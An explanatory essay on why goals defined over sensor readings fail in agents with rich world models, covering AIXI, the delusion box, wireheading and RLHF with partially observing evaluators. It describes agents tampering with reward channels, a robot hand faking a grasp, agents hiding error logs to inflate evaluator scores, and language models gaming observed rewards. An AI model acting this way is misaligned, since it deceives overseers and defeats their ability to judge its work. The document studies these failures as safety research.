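# Goals Defined by Simple Sensory Inputs, and Their Limits in Agents with Rich World Models

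## Sensors, world models and evaluators

An artificial agent receives sensor readings and chooses actions to pursue a goal. Its designers can define the goal in terms of those readings, such as a certain kind of picture, a sweet taste or a high number on a reward channel. But they usually want something in the world that the readings reflect only indirectly. This mismatch is a topic in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. A version of this mismatch also arises in brains, because animals are born with senses but without concepts.

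Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Environmental goals* illustrates the problem with a robot that is meant to put one apricot on a plate. The robot sees the room through a video camera. A person watches the plate and presses a button whenever she sees an apricot on it, which changes the robot's reward from 0 to 1. As long as the reward arrives only when an apricot is on the plate, a robot that learns to get the reward also learns to put an apricot there. The article lists four ways the robot could get the reward without an apricot: it could fool the person with an easily made fake, gain control of the button, alter the relation between the button and the signal it receives, or take over the reward channel itself.

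Ordinary talk about "what the robot sees" conflates several things here. Whether an apricot lies on the plate is a fact about the state of the world. The picture and the 1 are observations. The robot may also hold a belief about the plate, which can be right or wrong. The designer's goal is about the plate, not the picture or the button.

### The agent loop

The symbol *s* stands for the state of the world. In the example, *s* includes the plate and the fruit, and also the camera, the cable, the button and the person. At each step the agent picks an action *a* and receives an observation *o*, but it never receives *s* itself. The record of all actions and observations so far is the history, *h* = a₁o₁a₂o₂ … aₜoₜ. The probability that the world moves from *s* to *s′* after action *a* is T(s′ | s, a), and the probability that the sensors then report *o* is O(o | s′, a).

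An agent that knows or has learned these rules can work backwards from its history to a belief P(s | h), a probability for each state the world might be in. After a new action and observation it updates by Bayes' rule:

P(s′ | h, a, o) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) P(s | h)

The agent predicts how the state of the world has changed, then gives more weight to the states that would have produced the latest sensor readings. Its learned account of T and O is its *world model*. A *latent variable* is a quantity that the agent infers through the model and does not sense directly, such as whether the thing on the plate is a real apricot.

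An example with invented numbers shows how belief and picture differ. Suppose the robot takes an object from a box that it knows holds nine apricots and one wax copy, which looks the same as an apricot on camera. Its belief that an apricot lies on the plate is 0.9. A scale under the plate then gives a low reading, which one in ten apricots and eight in ten wax copies would produce. The belief drops to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.08), or about 0.53, while the picture stays the same.

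A world model does not have to contain objects. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) defines an environment as a probability distribution over what the agent will perceive, given its actions, and uses this definition for both the true environment and the agent's model of it. Such a model is adequate if it predicts the next picture and the next reward. Any representations of fruit, plates or people arise because they make prediction easier, and the learning process determines their form.

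### Reward, value and utility

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from scores, a *reward* is a single number that the agent receives at each step along with the observation. The *reward function* is the rule that determines the reward. The *evaluator* is whatever computes it, which may be a circuit, a program, a learned model or, in the apricot case, a person with a button.

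The *value function* is the agent's estimate of the reward still to come. For an agent that looks ahead to step *m*, the value of a history is the expected sum of future rewards given some way of choosing actions, V(h) = E[rₜ₊₁ + … + rₘ | h]. Carrying an apricot across the room earns no reward but has a high value if the robot expects a button press at the end. The agent receives rewards from outside but has to estimate values and correct them with experience.

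A *utility function* ranks outcomes, or whole histories, and an idealized agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) assigns this function to a "principal", who observes the state *s* and emits a score u(s). In the paper's example, a chess judge emits 1 when the agent has won, −1 when it has lost and 0 otherwise. The agent sees neither *u* nor the emitted score. It sees a reward r = dₛ(u(s)), where dₛ represents how the current state of the world alters the score before it reaches the agent. Normally dₛ leaves the score unchanged. An agent that tampers with its reward sensor changes dₛ, which is one form of self-delusion, meaning that the agent improves its sensory input instead of the state of the world that the input is meant to report.

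The agent receives observations and rewards, and computes beliefs and values. The utility function stays with the principal unless a designer finds a way to write it into the agent.

Textbooks place the evaluator outside the agent even when its hardware sits inside the robot's casing. By convention, whatever the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment, and the reward must belong there because it defines the task. This boundary is conceptual and does not physically protect the button, so an arm that can reach the plate may well reach the button too.

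### Sensory and environmental goals

A *sensory goal* is a goal that a fixed, simple function of the sensor reports scores. The function may look for orange pixels in the picture, or it may just add up the numbers on the reward channel. An *environmental goal* is a goal about the state of the world outside the agent, whether or not the agent senses it. In symbols, a sensory goal has the form f(o) and an environmental goal the form u(s). (The reward number counts as part of *o* here, since it too arrives through a channel.)

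The agent has no access to *s*, so it can only pursue u(s) by using its belief to compute the expected utility Σₛ P(s | h) u(s). Given the wax copy in the box and the low reading on the scale, an agent with the goal "an apricot is on the plate" scores its situation at 0.53, while an agent with the goal "the camera shows an apricot" scores it at 1 both before and after the weighing.

The distinction holds even though everything the agent computes ultimately depends on its history of inputs. For a fixed world model, the expected utility is a function of *h*, but that function depends on the whole model and changes whenever the model does, so it is neither simple nor fixed. The two goals can also lead to different evaluations of the same plan. Suppose the agent plans to put a screen in front of the camera and show a picture of an apricot on it. A competent world model predicts that the camera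 will report an apricot and that the plate will be empty. Given these predictions, the plan succeeds under f(o) but fails under u(s).

*Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (Yudkowsky, 2016) bases a test on this difference. A teacher shows an AI strawberries and other objects through a webcam, which the AI receives as patterns of pixels. The teacher means to convey that a strawberry is among the causes of the pixels, but the AI may learn that the pattern itself is the strawberry. A convincing demonstration would need an algorithm that has a causal model of its surroundings, can form concepts at any level of that model, including the raw data, and can spoof its own senses. The algorithm would then have to keep pursuing real strawberries even though it could fake the pixels. A demonstration without the ability to spoof would prove little, because an agent that cannot fool its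 camera behaves the same under either goal.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces the usual sum of rewards with a utility function over interaction histories, which greatly widens the range of goals an idealized agent can have. But a history is still a list of actions and percepts, so even an intricate goal over histories may not be about the plate.

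### Why designers begin with the sensors

Sensors exist before any learning takes place. When an engineer assembles a robot, its camera already delivers a grid of pixels of known size and its reward channel delivers one number per step, so the engineer can write a rule to score them. The robot has no variable for "apricot on the plate" at that point. Training may produce one, in a format that nobody wrote down. A goal about apricots would need a binding, a link from the stated goal to that variable, which the engineer can't create before the variable exists.

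Sensory scores are also easy to provide. The person with the button does not need to define an apricot, because she can recognize one by sight. She also does not need to score every step. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) notes that a reward of 1 or −1 at the end of a chess game and 0 at all other times is allowed. He adds that his idealized agent could learn from rather crude teachers if their rewards tend to favor the desired behavior.

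A designer who can express any task as a stream of numbers can also use one learning algorithm for all of them. Hutter reports that a single program learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the "reward hypothesis" that all of what we mean by goals can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a received number. The apricot example suggests a problem with the word "received". A sum of rewards may describe the designer's goal well if each reward depends on the true state, but badly if it depends on the signal that reaches the agent.

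### AIXI, the pure case

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that uses unlimited computing power to maximize the reward it receives through an input channel. It is useful here because, if it fails to do what its designers meant, the cause cannot be poor learning or short-sighted planning.

In each cycle *k* AIXI takes an action and receives an observation, for instance a camera image, together with a reward. Its hypotheses about the world are all the computer programs *q* that could turn its actions into its percepts. Each program starts with weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so a program ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. AIXI discards every program that disagrees with the history so far. It scores a course of action by the total future reward that the surviving programs predict:

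Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) × (rₖ + … + rₘ)

It then takes the first step of the best course, assuming that it will also choose well at every later step until its life ends at *m*. It learns only by discarding programs, and its motivation comes entirely from the bracket on the right, which contains only rewards.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes the weighted mixture of surviving programs as AIXI's world model. It also explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, though others may beat it in a particular environment. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and the approximations that improve steadily with more computing power remain impractical. The theory gives an upper limit on how well an agent can pursue a sensory goal.

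AIXI's knowledge is not expressed in terms that a designer could use. As Hutter puts it, any ontology (the kinds of things and states that a world model has terms for) is implicit in the programs. One program consistent with the observations so far might simulate a room with fruit in it, while another compresses the same pixels without representing fruit. The formula gives both programs equal weight if they are equally short and predict equally well.

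None of AIXI's hypotheses about the world can include AIXI itself, because the hypotheses are all computable and AIXI is not. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents "dualistic" and compares them to a man playing a video game, who uses a controller and a screen but is not in the game. The model therefore leaves out something that matters for the apricot robot, which is inside its room and made of parts that it can drop, damage or rewire. Genewein and colleagues point to a 2025 extension of the theory that places agents within the world they reason about. But even the original AIXI can model the camera, the teacher and everything else beyond its input channel, if a program could simulate them. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain, rewarded partly for its battery level and partly by human teachers. His list of questions to settle before releasing it includes whether it would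 manipulate or threaten the teachers to get more reward.

### What a richer world model contains

A world model can grow by gaining latent variables. An early model of the apricot room might contain little more than a correlation between orange patches and reward. A later one might represent a plate that stays put when the camera turns away, fruit with a weight and a stone inside, and wax that looks like fruit. The designer's scoring rule does not change when these variables are added.

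Models also come to predict further ahead. A robot that can foresee only three steps can't predict the benefit of a plan that begins with ordering wax and orange paint. Once it can foresee a month, it can estimate the value of placing the order as it would for any other action.

For this subject, the most important addition to the world model is a model of the sensors and the evaluator. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* traces the causes behind a single training label. A farm grows a strawberry, one user places it on a pedestal, and a second user sees it and classifies it. An agent trying to predict the label has reason to learn about every step, including the second user's eyesight and habits of judgement. Similarly, with the button, predicting the reward better requires a better model of the person who gives it, so ordinary learning adds a model of the evaluator to the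 world model without anyone having planned it.

The Arbital article turns this into a toy problem, which it describes as untested. Latent variables E₁ to Eₙ describe the environment, and E₁ stands for the apricot on the plate. During an early phase of training, the designers restrict the agent's actions so that only E₁ to Eₘ vary and the rest stay at zero. During this phase, the reward equals E₁ exactly. When the restriction ends, the remaining variables can vary too, and some of their settings yield reward more easily than apricots do, even though E₁ is 0. An agent trained on the reward with standard methods would be expected to switch to this easier source. The designers want the agent to use its wider range of actions to get E₁ more effectively, but the rewards from the early phase are consistent with either behavior.

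The essay *The Pointers Problem* traces several such failures to the fact that utility is a function of latent variables. That leaves two questions. What does a goal scored on sensor readings miss when the agent's world model contains things the goal doesn't include? And what could replace or extend such a goal so that it depends on the variables its designers had in mind?

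## What a sensory goal cannot tell apart

Suppose an apricot lies on the plate and the camera delivers a certain grid of pixels. Someone then takes the apricot away and stands a good photograph of the earlier scene in front of the lens, so that the camera delivers exactly the same grid. Call the first state of the world s₁ and the second s₂, and write O(s) for the observation that a state produces. A sensory goal gives a state the score f(O(s)). Here O(s₁) = O(s₂), and a function returns the same output whenever it receives the same input, so

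f(O(s₁)) = f(O(s₂)).

This proof assumes very little about *f* or the agent. The function *f* could count orange pixels or be a large neural network that recognizes apricots better than any person. The agent could be ignorant or very well informed. If the robot printed the photograph itself, it may put the probability of an apricot on the plate at 0.001. This belief has no effect on the score, because *f* takes only the picture as input.

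Noisy sensors don't change the result much. If two states produce each observation with the same probability, their expected scores Σₒ O(o | s) f(o) are equal.

A better choice of *f* does not help either. Suppose the designer values the apricot at 1 and the photograph at 0. Both states produce the same picture, so *f* must give them the same score. Its errors on the two states then add up to at least 1, so it is wrong by at least a half on one of them. A designer who learns of the photograph can lower the score for that picture, but this lowers the score for real apricots by the same amount.

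Equal scores make the agent indifferent between the states themselves, so its choice depends on how easily and reliably it can reach each one. If carrying the apricot works 90 times in 100 and propping up the photograph works 99 times in 100, an agent that maximizes *f* expects a score of 0.9 from the first plan and 0.99 from the second. It gets these estimates from its world model, so a better model helps it find whichever state is easiest to reach among those that produce the same picture.

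Extra sensors reduce the number of such states. A scale under the plate can distinguish the photograph from the fruit, unless the robot also puts a pebble of the right weight on the plate. Arbital argues that a second channel that reports tampering with the reward has the same problem, because an agent whose range of actions keeps growing must eventually be able to interfere with that channel too.

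*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot whose reward depends on how many messes it sees. The robot can get full reward by closing its eyes. The paper lists "partially observed goals" among the general causes of such failures.

### What a whole history can encode

It does not follow that an agent with only sense data to draw on must have a goal of this defective kind. Amodei and colleagues note that some reward function of actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective. The agent's expected utility is such a function:

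r(h) = Σₛ P(s | h) u(s).

If the agent's rules for the world and its sensors are correct, the average of *r*(*h*) over all histories equals the average of *u*(*s*) over all states at every step, however the agent chooses its actions. So an agent that maximizes the total of *r* also maximizes the total of *u*.

This score distinguishes the apricot from the photograph. In one history, the robot takes an apricot from a bowl and carries it to the plate. In the other, it prints the photograph and props it up in front of the lens. The last picture is the same in both, but r(h), which equals the belief in an apricot, might be 0.95 after the first history and 0.001 after the second.

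The record has to include the agent's actions as well as its observations, because the actions also change the state. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the belief state over both for this reason. If the robot's record contained only pictures, and the robot kept the photograph out of the camera's view while printing it, nothing in the record would indicate whether a later picture showed the photograph or real fruit.

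Let φ(h) be the part of the history that the goal takes as input. Any two histories with the same φ(h) get the same score. For a sensory goal, φ(h) is the latest observation. For r(h), it is the entire history. Even r(h) cannot distinguish two sequences of states that produce identical histories, as when somebody swaps the apricot for a wax copy before the robot arrives. But the robot can't tell them apart either, and a further observation may correct its mistake. A sensory goal can give the wrong score even when the robot knows the true state from earlier observations.

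Nobody can write down r(h) in advance. Even a toy robot with two possible pictures and four possible actions has 8²⁰ histories after 20 steps, about a billion billion. So the agent has to compute the score from its learned world model. Amodei and colleagues say the equivalent reward function is often "prohibitively hard to use in practice" because it involves complicated dependencies over long periods.

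Designers have mostly used simpler functions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on a reward that a neural network computed from the current observation and action or, in Atari games, from the preceding four observations. They mention in a footnote that a partially observable environment might call for a reward that depends on the whole sequence of observations.

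### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), analyzed the general case of the photograph trick with a hypothetical device they call the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step the agent outputs an ordinary action and a small program *d*. The world responds to the action with an observation oᵉ, the box runs *d* on it, and the agent receives o = d(oᵉ). At first *d* leaves every observation unchanged, but the agent may replace it with any program, including one that ignores the world and always outputs the same thing.

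Take an agent modelled on AIXI whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. It does not know at the outset that the box exists. Let P(DB) be its belief that it does, and let *r* be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. If it tries to use the box, it gets a reward of 1 when the box is real and at worst 0 otherwise, so it expects at least P(DB). If it ignores the box, it expects *r* when the box is real. When there is no box, Ring and Orseau generously allow it the maximum reward of 1. The agent will certainly use the box once

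P(DB) > r P(DB) + 1 − P(DB).

Collecting the terms gives P(DB)(2 − r) > 1, and hence

P(DB) > 1 / (2 − r).

With r = 0.6, the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. It is 0.5 for an agent that earns nothing honestly and about 0.91 for one that averages 0.9. These thresholds are upper limits, because the derivation assumes the agent would get perfect reward in a world without a box. If the agent expects 0.6 in that world too, a belief above 0.6 is enough.

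Learning about the world raises P(DB) because the box has effects that an agent can test. For example, the agent can send a program that turns the picture upside down and check whether the picture turns over. Suppose it starts with a belief of 0.01 and runs tests that always succeed if there is a box and succeed one time in ten if there is not. Each success multiplies the odds by ten, so its belief is about 0.50 after two successes and 0.91 after three, past the threshold of 0.71. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, notes that exploration can bring P(DB) arbitrarily close to 1. Getting better at the honest task raises *r* and therefore the threshold, but the threshold stays below 1 as long as the honest reward does.

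A better world model gives no protection here. Hibbard shows that the argument still applies if the agent replaces AIXI's mixture of programs with a single most probable model of its environment. What matters is that the utility depends on the observation after the box has altered it. (His own remedy is to compute utility from the learned model.)

Ring and Orseau compare this reward-seeking agent with three others. One of them, the goal-seeking agent, gets a utility of 1, only once, when its sequence of observations meets some condition, and the value of success halves with every step it has to wait. It can program the box to output the shortest sequence that meets the condition. If that takes 3 steps and meeting the condition without the box takes 10, the agent will use the box if P(DB) exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, which is less than 1 percent. Its goal covers the whole sequence of observations, but that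 sequence doesn't include the actions the agent took to program the box.

The prediction-seeking agent earns a point whenever it correctly predicts its next input. It also uses the box, because a constant stream is easier to predict than the world. Its predictions draw on both actions and observations, so access to the full history is evidently not enough to keep an agent engaged with the world, and the goal must also reward the right thing.

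Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, though its goal gives it no particular reason to seek apricots. Its utility rises as its history rules out more hypotheses about the environment, and an observation it dictated itself rules out very few. Ring and Orseau make this argument for a version of the agent that already knows the true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that the agent may prefer real observations if it cannot predict the environment and the box cannot produce truly random output, since pure noise could keep surprising it.

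Unlike the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, the reward-seeking agent needs to overwrite only its reward. This matters for safety because the agent can leave the rest of its input intact and continue to observe the world accurately. Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agent's code. The box supplies a reward of 1 at every step, so the agent can lose reward only if something changes its code. They argue that, in a simplified case, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive.

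These results are weaker than theorems. Ring and Orseau call them "statements" supported by "arguments", and Hibbard says the arguments "are not complete proofs though they are written formally." The results also concern idealized agents that maximize their utility by definition, whereas agents trained with reward do not necessarily come to pursue it.

A later result has a complete proof but starts from stronger assumptions. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, consider an agent whose reward depends only on observations. They assume that one manipulating action is available in every state and always yields the maximum reward of 1, while honest actions yield at most *c*, which is below 1. The agent discounts each further step by a factor γ, also below 1. Manipulating forever is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Acting honestly once and then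 doing as well as possible is worth at most c + γ/(1 − γ). Manipulating is therefore worth at least 1 − c more, so the agent always prefers it. Assuming that the manipulating action exists corresponds to P(DB) = 1 in Ring and Orseau's argument.

Africa and Ting tested the prediction on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, by having each model write an answer and then grade it. In one condition the grade was the reward, and in another the reward came from an external measure. On a summarization task, Llama trained on its own grades reached a reward of about 0.95 with a measured quality of about 0.05. Grades exceeded quality by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not, so the models overrated their summaries even without an incentive, and the reward link accounts for the remaining 0.37. On arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades but still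 got 75 percent of the answers right. The experiment is close to the assumptions of the proof because writing a high grade takes no effort or discovery, so it provides little evidence on whether an agent would find and exploit a less obvious channel.

Researchers have also built small worlds that contain something like a delusion box. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, includes a grid with one tile where an agent can alter its sensors so that every later reward reads as roughly 10¹⁶. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives each test environment both a reward that the agent observes and a hidden performance function that captures what the designers want.

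*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models in text versions of these environments. In Tomato Watering, the observed reward depends on how many tomatoes look watered, while the hidden score depends on how many are actually watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the observed reward and 3.41 on the hidden score. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both, which was the best hidden score of the four models tested but well below the maximum of about 15. The prompts did not describe the task or the rewards, so a gap between the scores may partly reflect a model's confusion about what to do. Confusion can also produce a good score, as in another environment where a model did well on the hidden measure because it mistook a shutdown tile for an item to collect.

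### Evaluators who see part of the state

A human evaluator can reason about a picture in ways that a pixel counter can't, but the picture still limits her judgement. Christiano and colleagues had people watch pairs of one- to two-second video clips and choose the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned a reward function that predicted these choices, and the agent trained to maximize the predicted reward. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how this method failed with a simulated robot hand. The hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but instead it moved between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Evaluators approved, which reinforced the movement.

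This could happen without the agent knowing what the evaluators believed. From the camera's position, a hand around the ball and a hand in front of it looked the same, and training settled on whichever one the agent reached. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. In terms of the proof, they changed O(s), not the evaluators, so that the two states no longer produced equivalent pictures.

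Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a general theory of this situation. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the now common method of fitting a reward function to people's comparisons and training a system on it. In their model, the agent sees the full state and the evaluator sees only an observation. She forms a belief B(s′ | o) about what happened and judges each run by its expected value under that belief. If G(s) is the true value of a run *s*, her judgement is

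G_obs(s) = Σ_s′ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′).

This formula depends on the actual run, a sequence of states *s*, only through O(s), so two runs that look the same get the same judgement, by the same proof as for the photograph. Lang and colleagues show that if each run produces a definite observation, RLHF with unlimited comparisons favors the policy, or way of choosing actions, with the highest average G_obs. J_obs denotes this average, and J denotes the average true value.

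They distinguish two kinds of error. The evaluator overestimates a run by E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G) and underestimates it by E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs). A policy shows "deceptive inflation" if, compared with a reference policy, it increases the average overestimation and raises J_obs. It shows "overjustification" if it reduces the average underestimation but lowers J, which means the agent gives up real value to look better to the evaluator.

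Their main theorem compares a policy that is best under J_obs, but not under J, with a policy that is best under J, but not under J_obs. Relative to the second policy, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. For every run, G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻, so for every policy, J_obs − J equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. The first policy, which RLHF prefers, has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the second, so this difference must be larger for it. That requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

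In one example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the evaluator believes with probability *p* that the agent hid a failure, and with probability 1 − *p* that it never tried. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0. The evaluator then scores a visible error at −5 and an empty log at −6*p*, so the agent gets a higher score by hiding the error whenever *p* is below 5/6. If *p* is 0.3, the evaluator gives −1.8 to a run worth −6. In simulations with an artificial evaluator, Lang and colleagues found that the trained agent switched from hiding errors to normal logging exactly where their own calculation predicted.

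More suspicion from the evaluator does not always help. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message by default. If the evaluator doubts that an empty log means success, RLHF trains the agent to produce long logs that she would rather not read, which is called overjustification.

If the system that learns from the feedback had exact information about what the evaluator believes on seeing each observation, it could attribute her approval to the state she had in mind. It still couldn't always infer what she wants. Suppose she sees a picture of an apricot and believes with probability 0.9 that it is real and 0.1 that it is a photograph. If she values a real apricot at 1 and a photograph at 0, the picture is worth 0.9 to her. She would give the same feedback if she valued real apricots at 0 and photographs at 9. A system that inferred the second set of values would produce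 photographs instead of real apricots.

Lang and colleagues show exactly what the feedback leaves undetermined. Besides an additive constant, it leaves open any change in values that some reward function on states could produce and whose expected value under the evaluator's belief is zero for every observation. They call the set of these changes the ambiguity. A broader term in reward learning is partial identifiability, which *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) defines as the existence of several rewards that are equally plausible given the feedback. In the apricot case, one more kind of observation removes the ambiguity. If the evaluator sometimes walks up to the plate and handles the fruit, her feedback on those occasions fixes the value of a real apricot at 1, and the value of a photograph must then be 0.

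Lang and colleagues tested a learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs in four versions of the software examples. It found the best policy in three of them, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none. In the fourth version, the learner still learned to hide errors because the ambiguity allowed it. They also proved that if there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred values.

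Several of their assumptions make the evaluator's task easier than it would be in reality. Her choices follow her expected values with only random error, and the agent can't influence what she sees by telling her how its work went. The problem also depends on the assumption that she does not know the agent's policy. If she knew it exactly and reasoned perfectly about its consequences, J_obs would equal J, and she could give correct feedback without watching the agent.

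The theory also requires the evaluator to hold probabilities over entire sequences of states, which no person does. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace these with beliefs about a limited set of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. The value of a run is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the evaluator likes it, and she bases her feedback on the features she believes are present. If the learner knows that she believed the hand had grasped the ball, it can count her approval as support for grasping, not for blocking the camera. The ambiguity disappears if her beliefs across all observations are varied enough to linearly span every combination of features that can occur.

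This version also covers evaluators who see everything but cannot judge it. Someone may see every line of a mathematical proof and still be unable to tell whether it is correct, so a valid proof and a subtly flawed one get the same score. Lang and Forré cite experiments by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which language models misled people who had limited time or skill to check answers and programs, a problem that better cameras would not have solved. Nobody can list a person's features exactly, but Lang and Forré prove that a less exact model of the person's beliefs is enough, as long as it can represent every set of values and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows. They suggest building such a model from a large pretrained network, but their work is theoretical and they do not test the idea.

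## How a learned value function stands in for sensory reward

A pixel counter or a person with a button can score an input only after it arrives, but a planning agent has to compare its options before it acts. Suppose the apricot robot could fetch fruit from the kitchen or the garden. Neither plan has produced a picture yet, so the sensory evaluator can't score either one.

The evaluator scores only the inputs an agent actually receives, so the agent needs another way to score the futures it imagines while planning. AIXI gets these scores from its hypotheses, but practical agents have to learn a function that estimates them. This function may rank plans differently than the evaluator would, so the agent can choose plans its designers didn't want even if the evaluator scores every actual input exactly as they intended.

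### Scoring positions that nobody has reached

The problem hardly arises in board games. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess, shogi and Go, has the rules of each game built in. During its search, it uses these rules to find the position that follows from a sequence of moves, to recognize the end of a game, and to score imagined games the same way as real ones, with −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and 1 for a win (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

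Most of the lines AlphaZero searches stop well before the end of the game, so it needs estimates too. A neural network takes a position and outputs *v*, a prediction of the result. After each game of self-play, training adjusts the network to reduce (result − *v*)². During training, AlphaZero simulates 800 lines per move, and whenever a line reaches the end of the game, the exact rule replaces the estimate. The board position is essentially the complete state of the game, so there is no equivalent of the photograph in front of the lens.

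A robot has no rule book for its room. MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, plans without one even in chess. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three learned functions. One turns the observations so far into a latent state z₀, a list of numbers. Another takes a latent state and a possible action, and outputs a predicted reward r̂ and the next latent state. The third estimates the value v̂ of a latent state, along with probabilities for the next action. An imagined plan of *n* steps then gets the score

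r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹r̂ₙ + γⁿv̂ₙ,

where γ discounts later rewards. Suppose the robot expects no reward during the three steps of fetching an apricot and a value of 0.9 at the end. With γ = 0.99, the plan scores 0.99³ × 0.9, or about 0.87. Every term is a prediction.

The true reward enters only during training. MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, runs its model forward five steps along the recorded actions, and adjusts all three functions so that the predicted rewards and values match what followed. The latent state only has to support good predictions of reward, value and the agent's own choices. It doesn't have to resemble the true state or contain enough information to reconstruct the observation. In board games, Schrittwieser and colleagues left out the reward prediction, so the result of the game reaches the search only through the value estimate. The search also doesn't detect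 the end of a game, so it can continue past checkmate, where the network should keep predicting the same value.

This works well. Schrittwieser and colleagues report that MuZero slightly outperformed AlphaZero at Go. It also benefited as much from ten seconds of search time as a program with a perfect model did, although it had trained with about a tenth of a second. On Atari, more search helped less, and the benefit leveled off at around 100 simulations. They suggest that the learned model may be less accurate for Atari.

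Dreamer, another series of agents, also learns to predict reward from a latent state. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains that this lets the agent evaluate imagined sequences of events without further contact with the environment. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without letting it interact with the game during training.

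Its training has three phases. First, the network learns to compress video frames into latent states and to predict the next states from the player's actions. Second, it learns to imitate the recorded actions and to predict rewards for completing 20 tasks, which Hafner and colleagues defined from events in the recordings. A "reward head", a small network attached to the world model, is trained to predict these rewards up to eight steps ahead.

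In the third phase the agent practices in imagination. Starting from a recorded moment, the world model generates a future, the policy chooses the actions in it, the reward head gives each step a reward *r*, and a value head estimates the reward to come, *v*. The value head learns to predict the return

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁].

Here cₜ is 0 if the episode has ended and 1 otherwise, γ is 0.997, and λ determines how much the return depends on the imagined future rather than on the value estimate. The last return in the sequence is the value estimate. Training makes actions more likely if their return was higher than the value estimate and less likely if it was lower. A penalty keeps the policy close to the behavior in the recordings. This phase uses no reward from the actual game, so the policy learns to maximize the output of the reward head.

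Hafner and colleagues tested the trained agent in 1,000 hour-long games. It made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent of them and found diamonds in 0.7 percent. An agent that was based on the vision-language model Gemma 3 and only imitated recorded play made an iron pickaxe in 11 percent. Practice in imagination helped most with the hardest items, so predicted reward was a good enough substitute to improve real play.

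The imagined Minecraft was an imperfect substitute for the real game. When a person played inside it, 14 of 16 tasks worked, but inventory items sometimes changed over time. The choice of training data can also make imagined futures too favorable. Half of the sequences that Hafner and colleagues used in the later phases showed a player completing a task. They kept those sequences out of the video predictor's training to avoid "optimistic generations", in which the model would predict success too readily.

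Other researchers handle inaccurate reward predictions differently. The robot-control method in *Dream to Remember* (2026) uses a small network to predict from a latent state whether the robot has completed its task. It ends an imagined sequence once the network's confidence that the task is complete exceeds 0.90, partly so that the robot can't keep collecting reward after finishing. The paper uses no learned reward with one of its world models because that model is not accurate enough to optimize a policy inside it. *Perception into Imagination* (2026) addresses the difference between latent states that come from observations and those the model has imagined. Its method also runs the model along recorded actions without giving it the observations, and trains the reward head to predict the actual rewards from these imagined states.

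These agents' learned reward and value functions take latent states as input, so the agents don't need to apply a rule to imagined pixels. A latent state may carry information about things the camera no longer shows. Such a function can therefore give a high value to an apricot behind a screen, which no function of the current picture can do. Whether it continues to do so depends on further training.

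### A spider out of sight

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI systems might acquire their motives, illustrates this in *Reward Function Design* (2025) by comparing a big spider that an animal can see with one that it can't see but has reason to believe is nearby. Both are bad for the animal. A genome can specify a circuit that detects the visible spider and issues a negative reward, but it can't specify one that detects the belief in a hidden spider, because that belief is a state of a learned world model and the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will encode it.

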